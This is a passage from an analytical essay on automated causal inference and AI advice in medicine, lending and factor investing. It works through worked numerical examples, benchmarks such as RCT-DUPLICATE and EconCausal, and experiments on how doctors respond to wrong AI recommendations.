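MRAgent automates almost all of the surrounding work. According to Bazgir and colleagues, it finds and tests pairs of exposures and diseases, checks whether anyone has already analysed a pair, retrieves the genetic data and writes a report. They see the speed as an advantage, which it probably is for a researcher with one well-chosen question. But checking for earlier analyses mainly prevents duplication, and it can steer the agent towards pairs that no one had a good reason to study.

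Suppose an agent tests 1,000 pairs for a causal effect, 50 of which have one, and detects 80% of those, or 40. At the usual 5% significance threshold, it will also report effects for about 48 of the other 950 pairs, so more than half of its positive reports will be wrong even if every genetic assumption holds. A scientist who reads only one of those reports can't see that the agent ran 999 other tests.

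### When insurance claims agree with trials

The strongest evidence that causal analysis of medical records sometimes works comes from RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce randomized trials using US insurance claims. Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues reported the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*.

For each of 32 trials, the team selected patients in the claims data who would have met the trial's entry criteria, then compared those starting one treatment with similar patients starting the alternative. This approach, called *trial emulation*, avoids several common errors because the analysts must specify who is eligible, when treatment starts and how long follow-up lasts.

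The correlation between the claims results and the trial results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials the team could imitate closely with the data and 0.53 for the other 16. Claims data describe some treatments poorly, such as those that start during a hospital stay, and agreement was weaker where the team had to ask a somewhat different question from the trial's.

A correlation of 0.93 is impressive, but it measures only whether the results rise and fall together. It would be just as high if every claims analysis exaggerated the benefit by the same amount. The team also divided the trials into close and less close emulations after the main analysis, so the difference between the two groups needs confirmation. Because the team had chosen trials that seemed possible to emulate, the result applies to carefully selected questions handled by specialists, a very different situation from an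 agent picking its own question.

Most tests of agents on health records have not measured whether the agents' causal conclusions are correct. *HealthFlow* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for medical data analysis and a benchmark of 110 tasks taken from research papers. Language models grade the answers, with 70% of the score for sound methods, 20% for presentation and 10% for the quality of the files produced. A well-presented analysis that omits an important confounder could still earn a good grade if the grader misses the omission.

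RCT-DUPLICATE suggests a better test. Researchers could give an agent patient records and the protocol of a trial whose results are still unpublished, then compare the agent's estimate with the trial's result. If the trial were already published, the agent might reproduce the result from its training data.

### Near misses and patient harm

None of these cases includes a documented instance of a patient harmed by the software's conclusion. The pneumonia researchers found the fault before the trial, the AI Clinician's developers had tested it only on past records when they replied to their critics, and Rhee never meant to treat anyone. OVISS is different because nobody has shown that its rule is wrong. If doctors start vasopressin earlier because of it, patients could benefit or be harmed, and the randomized evidence doesn't yet show which.

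The lack of documented harm is only mildly reassuring, because this kind of harm is hard to detect. If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home on a model's advice, some would have died of pneumonia. But pneumonia also kills patients who receive good care, so no single death would have shown that the software was at fault. A harmful prediction can even make a model look more accurate, as in the earlier radiotherapy example.

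The cases also can't be used to estimate how often such faults occur. People wrote about the asthma rule because it was so obviously wrong, and a subtler fault might never have attracted attention. Estimating a rate would require a list of all the systems in use, including those that worked, and a trustworthy answer to compare each one with. RCT-DUPLICATE comes closest to providing such a comparison, but it covers expert analyses, not the automated tools that hospitals might buy.

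## What happened when automated causal conclusions reached lending and investment

Doctors can sometimes check a causal claim against a randomized trial, but investors almost never can, because nobody can randomly assign share prices to companies. Lenders could randomly vary the credit limits and interest rates they set, but most of their records come from deliberate decisions.

### Controls chosen by fit

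Factor investing means buying stocks that share a measurable trait, called a factor, that supposedly explains why some stocks earn more than others. A fund using the value factor, for example, buys shares in companies whose accounting value is high relative to their share price. Many factor funds hold more of the stocks that score highly on a factor. Long-short funds also *short* the stocks with the lowest scores, selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price falls.

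Marcos López de Prado, who heads quantitative research at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, is a leading critic of how researchers find these factors. In *Causal Factor Investing* (2023) he argues that such funds rely on a claim that almost nobody states, namely that exposure to the factor *causes* higher returns. Factor researchers use ordinary regression and test whether the factor's coefficient differs from zero, whereas someone who only wanted good forecasts would use methods that accept some bias in exchange for accuracy.

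*Causality and Factor Investing* (López de Prado and Zoonekynd, 2025) traces many errors to the choice of control variables. Researchers often choose controls by how much each one improves the fit, but fit doesn't distinguish confounders from colliders. A company's debt might affect both its value score and its returns, which would make debt a confounder. Its quality rating might be affected by both, which would make the rating a collider.

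In the earlier side-effects calculation, adding a collider changed a slope from 0.5 to −0.25. Suppose the same numbers apply to stocks, where X is the value score, Y is the percentage return over the next year, and C is a quality rating published at the end of that year. A fund that buys a stock with a score of 1 and shorts one with a score of −1 can expect to gain 1%. A fund that relies on the −0.25 slope makes the opposite trades and can expect to lose 1%.

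The negative slope holds only among stocks with the same year-end rating, which nobody knows when placing the trade. López de Prado and Zoonekynd point out that by the time an investor observes the collider (here, the rating), the return is already fixed. They expect such models to look good in backtests, which simulate a strategy on past data. But a backtest that used only the information available on each trading day should catch this particular error.

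### Thirteen changes of sign

To show that colliders matter in practice, López de Prado and Zoonekynd analysed Barra risk models, which investment firms use to break down a portfolio's risk. They ran the PC algorithm on the daily factor returns of 85 models and combined the graphs, keeping links that appeared in at least a third of them. They listed 26 regressions in which adding a collider reverses the sign of a coefficient. In the model for Chile, adding earnings quality changes the coefficient of earnings yield on growth from 0.082 to −0.028, while raising adjusted R-squared from 0.10 to 0.23.

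The list is less impressive than it looks. The 26 regressions include only 13 distinct ones, each listed twice with identical figures, for the long-term and short-term versions of a model. Some coefficients are tiny, such as one that goes from 0.0003 to −0.0003. The regressions relate one factor to another, so none shows a fund buying a stock it should have shorted.

A bigger problem is that a change of sign doesn't show which sign is right. Adjusting for severity in the earlier drug table also reversed the sign, and in the first story that corrected the error. López de Prado and Zoonekynd treat the added variables as colliders because of the arrows in their graph, but an algorithm, PC, produced that graph. PC assumes there are no hidden common causes, which is hard to accept for stock factors that all respond to interest rates and news. The analysis therefore shows that conclusions depend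 on the controls, but not that standard regressions get the sign wrong.

*Causal Factor Investing* gives a hypothetical example that better supports the use of expert argument. A researcher claims that investors notice underpriced stocks and buy them, which pushes prices back towards fundamental value. A referee asks for a control for the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. The researcher replies that buying pressure widens the spread, and that price movements also widen it because dealers lose money on them. That would make the spread a collider, a shared effect of both, so controlling for it would be a mistake. The referee doubts that price movements widen the spread, so their disagreement is now about a specific, testable claim.

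### Losing money with the right sign

*Why Has Factor Investing Failed?* goes further and claims that these errors can cause systematic losses even when every estimated premium has the correct sign. In an invented example of how this can happen, a fund wants exposure to factor F, but returns also depend on a hidden factor Z, whose correlation with F is 0.5.

| | Asset 1 | Asset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True exposure to F | 0.5 | 1.0 |
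| True exposure to Z | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Estimated exposure to F when Z is missing | 0.6 | 1.4 |

By the omitted-variable formula, each estimate equals the true exposure to F plus half the exposure to Z. To get one unit of F, the fund buys 1.25 units of asset 2 and shorts 1.25 units of asset 1, because 1.25 × (1.4 − 0.6) = 1. It gets only 0.625 units of F, plus 0.75 units of Z. If F earns 4% a year and Z loses 6%, the fund loses 2% a year instead of gaining the 4% it expected.

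### Forecasts and rewards for risk

In *Causal Factor Analysis is a Necessary Condition for Investment Efficiency* (Lopez de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2025), the critics made their strongest claim, which is in the title. An efficient portfolio has the highest expected return for its level of risk. Rodriguez Dominguez (2025), in *Is Causality Necessary for Efficient Portfolios?*, replied that forecasts can produce a good portfolio without any causal interpretation. The usual yardstick is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe rate divided by its volatility. For a standard portfolio built from forecasts,

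Sharpe ratio achieved = best possible Sharpe ratio × ρ,

where ρ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the forecasts line up with true expected returns, given the risks. Forecasts that are all half the correct size still have a ρ of 1. If ρ falls to 0.5, the portfolio achieves half the best possible ratio.

Rodriguez Dominguez also shows that omitting a confounder does not always reverse the sign of an estimate. In his example, the omitted-variable bias has the opposite sign to the true slope. If the slope is 0.5 and the bias is −0.3, the estimate is 0.2, which is too small but still positive. The sign changes only if the bias is larger in magnitude than the slope.

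One counterexample is enough to refute the claim of necessity, but it doesn't show that real factor models are mostly sound, because nobody can calculate ρ without knowing the true expected returns. Rodriguez Dominguez considers shrinkage more likely than reversal under moderate confounding, but the strength of the confounding is the point in dispute.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Causal Factor Investing* accepts that biased coefficients are not a problem for investors who trade on predictions and aren't seeking exposure to a particular factor. A fund that promises only returns can use a biased coefficient, at least until market conditions change, but one that promises clients exposure to the value factor needs the coefficient to be correct.

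Other researchers defend factors as rewards for risk. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French argued in 1996 that companies close to bankruptcy have low share prices and that investors demand extra return for holding their shares. López de Prado objects that such explanations don't specify a mechanism that could be proved wrong. His objection is fair for vague versions of the idea, but researchers can test the bankruptcy explanation. If value stocks pay a premium for bankruptcy risk, they should do worst when bankruptcies rise.

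### What a market hedge removes

A stock's *beta* is the slope from regressing its return on the market's return. Many investors read a beta of 1.2 as meaning that a 1% rise in the market causes a 1.2% rise in the stock. Cohen (2025), in *Rethinking Beta*, objects that a market index is an average of stock returns, usually including the stock itself. In a causal diagram, an arrow from today's index to today's stock return would therefore create a loop. An analyst can avoid the loop by using the previous period's index or leaving the stock out of the index.

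Cohen considers it more plausible that economic news moves both the stock and the index. Suppose such news moves the index one for one and the stock by 1.2 times as much, and the index also has its own noise, with a quarter of the news's variance. The regression then gives a beta of 1.2/1.25 = 0.96. An investor who shorts 0.96 units of the index for each unit of the stock is "beta-neutral". But if bad news takes 10% off the index, the stock falls by 12%, the hedge gains 9.6%, and the investor loses 2.4%.

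The hedge is still useful because, even with the added index noise, it removes 80% of the variance that the news would have caused, whether or not beta is causal. The danger is assuming that a market-neutral portfolio is safe from a recession. Cohen reports that the betas of large US companies shrink when he controls for measures of economic shocks, which fits the common-cause account. His paper, a preprint, uses daily or less frequent data, so it could miss effects that pass from index trading to individual stocks within minutes.

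### Repayment that lenders never see

Because rejected applicants leave no repayment records, a risky group can look safe. Suppose 1,000 people with low incomes apply for a loan, and 200 of them have worked for the same employer for years, which loan officers learn in conversation but don't record. Those 200 would default 5% of the time, and the other 800 would default 25% of the time. The officers approve only the 200, so the repayment records show a 5% default rate for low-income borrowers, although the rate for all 1,000 applicants would be 21%.

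The records then show low-income borrowers defaulting at a rate of 5%. If the lender replaced the officers with software trained on those records, the software might approve all 1,000 applicants, and 210 of them (21%) would default. As with the asthma patients, expert judgment kept the bad outcomes out of the data. Approving a random sample of the applicants whom officers reject would reveal the problem, but about a quarter of those loans would default.

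Now suppose that human underwriters gave safer customers higher credit limits, as the shopping platform's algorithm did in the earlier example.

| | Low limit | Defaults | High limit | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| Risky | 400 | 48 (12%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 36 (7.2%) |

High credit limits increase default among both safer and riskier customers, but they appear to reduce it by 2.8 percentage points overall because underwriters gave them more often to customers who seemed safer. If the lender moved everyone from a low to a high limit, the default rate would rise from 7% to 12%. An analyst can correct for this bias if the file records how safe each customer seemed. If the underwriters didn't record that judgment, the lender needs data in which limits varied for reasons unrelated to customers' risk.

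Credit-score cut-offs can provide such variation because some US card issuers raise limits abruptly at certain scores, giving a customer just above the cut-off noticeably more credit than a nearly identical customer just below it. In a 2018 study, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used 743 of these jumps. For each extra dollar of credit limit, customers with the lowest scores borrowed nearly 60 cents more within a year, while those with the highest scores barely increased their total borrowing. Higher limits also increased default losses among low-score customers, which reduced the bank's profit on the extra credit. The results come from cards issued around the 2008 financial crisis and apply most directly to customers near a cut-off.

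Interest rates are harder to study because a high rate can change both who borrows and how they repay. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman separated these effects in an experiment published in 2009. A South African lender mailed about 58,000 loan offers with randomly chosen rates, then gave some people who accepted a lower rate than the one offered. Comparing borrowers who accepted the same offer but paid different rates isolates the effect of the rate on repayment. The lender also promised some borrowers, chosen at random, cheaper future loans if they repaid. Karlan and Zinman roughly estimated that 13% to 21% of defaults came from borrowers' responses to the loan terms. A lender using only its ordinary records could not have separated those defaults from the rest.

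### A reason for refusal is not advice

When a lender refuses an application, it often gives the main reasons, such as "savings too low". Each reason is a feature that lowered the applicant's score, but the applicant will probably read it as advice. Researchers use the word *recourse* for the steps a refused applicant could take to get a different decision.

Suppose a lender calculates a score by doubling an applicant's income and adding her savings, both in thousands of dollars, and the pass mark is 100. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20 scores 80. Based on the formula alone, she might be advised to increase her savings by 20 or her income by 10. But if she saves half of any extra income, raising her income by 8 is enough, because it adds 16 points directly and 4 through savings. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in 2021 that recourse, the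 advice given to people on how to change an unfavorable decision, should account for such causal links, since advice that ignores them can require more effort than necessary or fail.

Passing the mark doesn't necessarily make her more likely to repay. Suppose savings predict repayment only because people with secure jobs save more. If she borrows 20,000 from her brother for a month, she will pass, but she will be no more likely to repay the loan and will owe her brother money. Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup therefore proposed in 2023 that recourse should recommend only actions that improve the underlying outcome. This would also protect the lender, because savings would stop predicting repayment if many applicants borrowed money to pass.

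Both proposals require causal knowledge that an ordinary scoring model doesn't contain. The model can identify which features lowered the score, but someone has to work out separately which changes would help the borrower repay.

### Findings from somewhere else

An analyst could ask a language model for this missing knowledge. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on findings from leading economics and finance journals. The test gives each model a treatment, an outcome and a description of the setting, and the model must predict whether the study reported a positive, negative, mixed or statistically insignificant effect. On the 860 finance questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 83.1% of the time.

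The more practical test also gives the model a related study from another setting. For example, the model is given the finding that a larger subsidy increased insurance take-up in a Chinese province and must predict the effect of subsidies on a US health insurance exchange. The table shows average accuracy on 415 such pairs.

| | Without the related study | With the related study |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies found the same kind of effect (291 pairs) | 83.3% | 87.7% |
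| The studies found different effects (124 pairs) | 55.8% | 44.3% |
| All pairs | 75.1% | 74.8% |

The related study helped when its result carried over and hurt when it didn't, so the average hardly changed. A bank that gives its AI system a study from another country could therefore make the answer worse in the cases where local conditions matter most. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% when the effects differed, much better than average, so this weakness may be diminishing. In small tests on some other models, increasing reasoning effort did not consistently improve results.

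Models were right on only 19% of questions where the study reported no significant effect. This matters for lending and investment, where the useful answer is often that a change would do nothing. But an insignificant result may also come from a study that was too small, so a model that predicts a positive effect could be correct even when the answer key marks it wrong. A language model extracted the key from the papers, and economists who checked a sample approved 86.6% of the retained entries, so some of the best models' apparent errors may be errors in the key.

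### A bankruptcy graph without an answer key

In *ARCADIA*, Maturo, Riccio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 draw causal graphs of corporate bankruptcy. They studied how an earlier change in profit margin affected bankruptcy, using data on 434 medium-sized and large Italian firms, half of which went bankrupt in 2018 or 2019. GPT-5 proposed a graph, a program ran statistical checks on it, and GPT-5 revised the graph for up to ten rounds.

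All 59 graphs were "valid", but this only means that they contained the treatment and the outcome, and GPT-5 was prompted to include both. Nobody knows the true graph, so the graphs couldn't be checked against it. GOLEM, an older algorithm, also had a perfect validity score, although its graphs on the smaller sets of variables typically had only two variables and one arrow. ARCADIA's graphs had no arrows running backwards in time, whereas the older algorithms drew many, but GPT-5 had the time order in its prompt. Maturo and colleagues present this as a strength of their method. Supplying the time order is a sensible way to build a graph, but it makes the comparison poor evidence of better causal reasoning.

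The other checks don't replace a true graph either. One tests whether adjusting for some set of variables would identify the effect. If a graph contains only recorded variables and the outcome doesn't cause the treatment, adjusting for the treatment's direct causes is enough. Bankruptcy comes last in these data, so such a graph should always pass if it respects the time order. Management quality could still confound the result, because it isn't in the accounts. Maturo and colleagues acknowledge this threat and ask GPT-5 to suggest recorded variables that could stand in for such factors, but the data can't show whether those substitutes are good enough.

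Maturo and colleagues report that the graphs were similar in size from run to run, but not whether they contained the same arrows. They also don't estimate how much a better margin would reduce bankruptcy, which was the original question. A change in tax or energy costs that affected only some firms' margins could provide an outside check, if it affected their survival only through those margins.

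### Losses that nobody reports

None of these studies traces a measured loss at a named fund or lender to a mistaken causal claim. The closest evidence is the poor performance of factor strategies in general. López de Prado and Zoonekynd, in an article published by CFA Institute (2025), report that a US multi-factor index has had a Sharpe ratio of 0.17 before costs since 2007, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that factor investing has not delivered value.

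The figures are too imprecise to support that conclusion. With the reported t-statistic of 0.69, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.65, and the upper end would be a very good result. The figures also don't show why returns were low. Researchers may have picked factors that worked by chance, or other investors may have competed the profits away. López de Prado and Zoonekynd describe several costs of ignoring causality, including misallocated capital and excessive trading, but their primer doesn't quantify them or report returns from a portfolio built their way.

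Firms have little reason to fill this gap. A profitable model is a trade secret, and admitting that a model failed could bring lawsuits or drive away clients. Many firms probably don't know what their errors cost. When defaults increase after a lender raises credit limits, managers can blame the economy. The lender in the credit-limit example could have tested this explanation by leaving limits unchanged for a random tenth of its customers. About 7% of that tenth would have defaulted, compared with about 12% of the rest, and managers could not have blamed the difference on a recession, which would have affected both groups.

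## Experiments on how far clinicians trust wrong AI advice

The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective did no harm, because someone with medical knowledge read the rule and doubted it. Experiments can measure how reliably doctors catch such errors, because the experimenter decides when the advice is wrong. Most of these experiments are about diagnosis, where an AI system names a disease and a later test can often show whether it was right. There is no such test for a claim about a treatment's effect on a patient, so results from diagnosis are only indirect evidence about how doctors handle causal claims.

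### Doctors and a drug that did nothing

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, directly tested beliefs about a treatment effect. They recruited doctors through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. The instructions said that the drug was still under development and had not yet been proved to work. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

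The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, because 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. Afterwards, the doctors rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The right answer was 0 for both groups, but the average ratings were 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

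In the first experiment, 105 doctors rated a drug that worked. Recovery rates were 70% with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was the difference, 50. The doctors' average ratings were 69.5 and 51.0.

The two sets of ratings are almost the same, even though the drug's true effect was 50 points in one experiment and zero in the other. For the "highly sensitive" patients, both ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The doctors may have rated how often treated patients got better and paid little attention to the untreated ones. If so, the 51.0 in the first experiment was probably close to the true effect by luck, since other doctors gave a similar rating to a drug that did nothing.

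The AI label explains only part of the error. Doctors gave the useless drug 47 points even in patients the AI had labelled less sensitive, and earlier research had shown that people tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The effect of the label is the gap between the two groups' ratings, which was 18.5 points in the first experiment and 20.4 in the second. There was no group of unlabelled patients, so it's impossible to tell whether the labels raised one rating, lowered the other, or did both.

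### Too few untreated patients to compare

The doctors could have discovered the mistake by comparing treated with untreated patients, but because they trusted the labels, they had little to compare. The table shows what an average doctor would have seen, calculated from the doctors' treatment rates and the programmed recovery rates. Each row covers 30 patients.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered | Average rating | Right answer |
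|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the second experiment, doctors gave the useless drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients, which left only six or seven untreated. They saw about 16 patients take the drug and recover, and could easily have overlooked the four or five who recovered without it.

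With the working drug, the label even appeared to be correct. About 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 14 of the others, but only because doctors had treated more of them. In the same way, the ECMO policy described earlier produced results that seemed to justify it.

Scarce evidence doesn't fully explain the ratings, though. With 23 or 24 treated patients and six or seven untreated ones, a doctor could estimate the drug's effect only to within about 40 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. But estimates for a useless drug would still centre on zero, so an average rating of 67.6 is far too high. A doctor who ignored the labels would have had about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, which would have reduced the margin to about 23 points. Most of the doctors therefore had enough information to doubt that the drug worked well,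 but didn't use that information.

Doctors who gave the useless drug more often also rated it higher, especially for the "less sensitive" patients (a correlation of 0.57). This fits the idea that treating more patients strengthens the illusion, but doctors who came to believe in the drug would also have prescribed it more. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these two explanations.

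They had also expected doctors with a favourable view of AI to follow the labels more closely. In the first experiment, neither general attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of this system predicted how often doctors gave the drug. If the same is true in hospitals, a questionnaire won't identify the staff who are likely to trust a faulty tool.

The task was much simpler than medical practice. The doctors knew only each patient's label, so they had no clinical knowledge to weigh against it, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been tested. Vinas and colleagues expect that doctors would have paid more attention to the recoveries if the instructions had called the system experimental. But in practice, doctors rarely see 60 similar patients in a row or learn each outcome immediately. They also have good reason not to withhold a drug they believe in just to see what happens,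 so their own experience would usually provide an even poorer comparison between treated and untreated patients.

The experiments don't show that doctors trust an AI label more than the same label from a colleague. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes when the instructions did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI. This suggests that the label matters more than its source, though the two studies had different participants.

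### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of diagnostic advice that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

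Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Participating doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

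These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the other three, where the gap was about 23 points. On the same assumption, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, compared with 90.5% in the control group. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

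Training did not fully protect the doctors in this trial from wrong AI advice. The trial can't show how often such advice would cause harm in practice, because the researchers chose the error rate. Doctors might also have become suspicious of a tool that was wrong half the time, so a single error from a usually reliable tool could be more persuasive.

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu objected to calling the result automation bias. They argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, and that a doctor who received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook might have done just as badly. Their objection is a good one because both groups had access to ChatGPT and the only planned difference was the inserted errors, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The trial therefore measured the effect of wrong advice, but couldn't show whether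 it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

To separate them, researchers would need a group of doctors who received the same wrong recommendations under a colleague's name. If those doctors also scored about 73%, wrong advice from AI would be no more misleading than wrong advice from a colleague. If they scored 80%, deference to the AI would account for most of the drop. Some doctors should also receive the *correct* recommendations under a colleague's name. Otherwise, doctors who pay less attention to colleagues would appear to be good at spotting errors.

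A group without any recommendations would answer the more practical question of whether doctors do better with the tool than without it. If they would have scored 65% unaided, even a tool with errors in half the cases improved their work on average, but if they would have scored 80%, they were better off without it. Other research doesn't settle which is more likely. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, a later trial that found a modest improvement on patient care tasks, and signs of larger benefits after training.

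The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. Correct advice helped a great deal, so the overall effect of such a tool depends on how often it is wrong. Rodman and Zwaan, in a 2026 article summarized in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, propose judging a system by whether doctor and AI together reason better than the doctor alone.

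The choice of remedy depends on whether doctors defer to AI in particular or would believe the same error from anyone, though the effect on the patient is the same. Warnings about AI might reduce deference to machines, but a doctor who would believe the error from a colleague needs a way to check the claim itself. The team has since tested one kind of remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

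### Explanations that persuade either way

One safeguard is to have the AI system explain its recommendation, so that the doctor can spot bad reasoning. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five medications to prescribe. For each question, they first divided 100 points among the options according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without a written explanation, and could change their answer.

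Khanna and colleagues call these decisions diagnostic, although the students were choosing treatments. The task still didn't directly test causal judgment. Each question had one official answer, so students had to know which drug doctors recommend but never had to judge its effects from evidence.

GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time. When it was right, explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, and when it was wrong, they lowered it by 4.9. The average effect was therefore positive:

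0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3 percentage points.

If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in medicine they aren't. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain, because another draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6.

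Explanations of wrong advice did more harm when the AI also stated its uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw GPT-4o's two leading options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced accuracy by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 points with two options. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation removes the doubt that the probabilities would otherwise create.

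They attribute the harm to the way a language model writes explanations. If it misreads a case, it bases both the recommendation and the explanation on the same misreading, and the text is as fluent as when it is right. The students had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. With explanations, they changed their answers as if GPT-4o were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. But both figures are above its true accuracy, so they trusted it too much in either case.

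In two experiments, AI explanations harmed diagnosis in some cases. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain over no explanation. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with various forms of AI support, and text explanations led them to rely on the AI too much. When the AI's conclusion was wrong, even an accurate explanation did harm by making participants more likely to agree with the AI.

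The last finding is particularly relevant to causal analysis because a report can describe its data and method accurately and still miss a hidden confounder. A doctor who checks every sentence would find no error and might therefore trust the conclusion more. Nobody appears to have tested this with treatment-effect estimates.

Clinical experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice in diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

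Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results among experienced primary care doctors diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations from a language model helped these doctors whether or not the AI was right. However, the doctors did worse when they saw a wrong suggestion before forming their own opinion.

Khanna and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because explanations of wrong advice did the most damage (12.4 points) to students who were competent but unsure of themselves. Those students had done well on a short test and had little clinical experience. A good but unsure student may defer to a fluent argument, while a doctor who has seen hundreds of rashes can compare the argument with the picture. Even long experience may not help much with a causal claim, since the doctors in the drug experiment had practised for more than ten years on average.

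### Doctors who doubted a useful signal

All these experiments concern *over-reliance*, which means following wrong advice. *Under-reliance* is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. A hospital could eliminate over-reliance by having its doctors ignore AI, so a fair assessment has to measure both.

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a survey experiment on diagnosis with 372 Danish primary care doctors. Each doctor read descriptions of six fictitious patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of infection. The doctor then received a positive or negative result and revised the estimate. The experiment randomly assigned each doctor to receive results from either an AI tool or a dipstick, a cheap urine test that doctors use all the time. The survey gave the same accuracy for both, stating that they detect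 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of patients without one.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having an infection. Among 200 such patients, 100 are infected, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 100 without an infection, 40 also test positive. The probability of infection is therefore 80/120, or 67%, after a positive result and 20/80, or 25%, after a negative one. A positive result should raise the doctor's estimate by 17 percentage points, and a negative result should lower it by 25.

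On average, the dipstick moved the doctors' estimates by 18.5 points, and the AI signal moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. About a third of the doctors in the AI group (34.1%) hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. Doctors who ignored the AI tended to mention general scepticism or a lack of transparency. Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on.

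Under-reliance also affected treatment. The doctors gave too little weight to negative AI signals in particular. They were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI signal than after a negative dipstick, so some of those patients would take a drug they didn't need.

The 41% may overestimate the sceptical doctors' mistake. The AI tool used the patient's medical history, and the doctors had already read part of that history before making their first estimate. If the AI signal partly repeated what they knew, they were right to change their estimate less than they would for a new urine test.

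A second part of the experiment weakens that defence. The doctors saw both signals, which always agreed. Some learned that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick result into account, so the dipstick added nothing new. These doctors changed their estimates almost exactly as much as those who believed the two signals were independent. Doctors who fail to allow for an overlap they have been told about are unlikely to have allowed for a subtler one on their own.

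The same mistake could easily occur with causal claims. If two AI agents analyse the same hospital records and both conclude that a drug works, a doctor may treat their conclusions as two independent pieces of evidence, even though a confounder missing from the records would mislead both agents.

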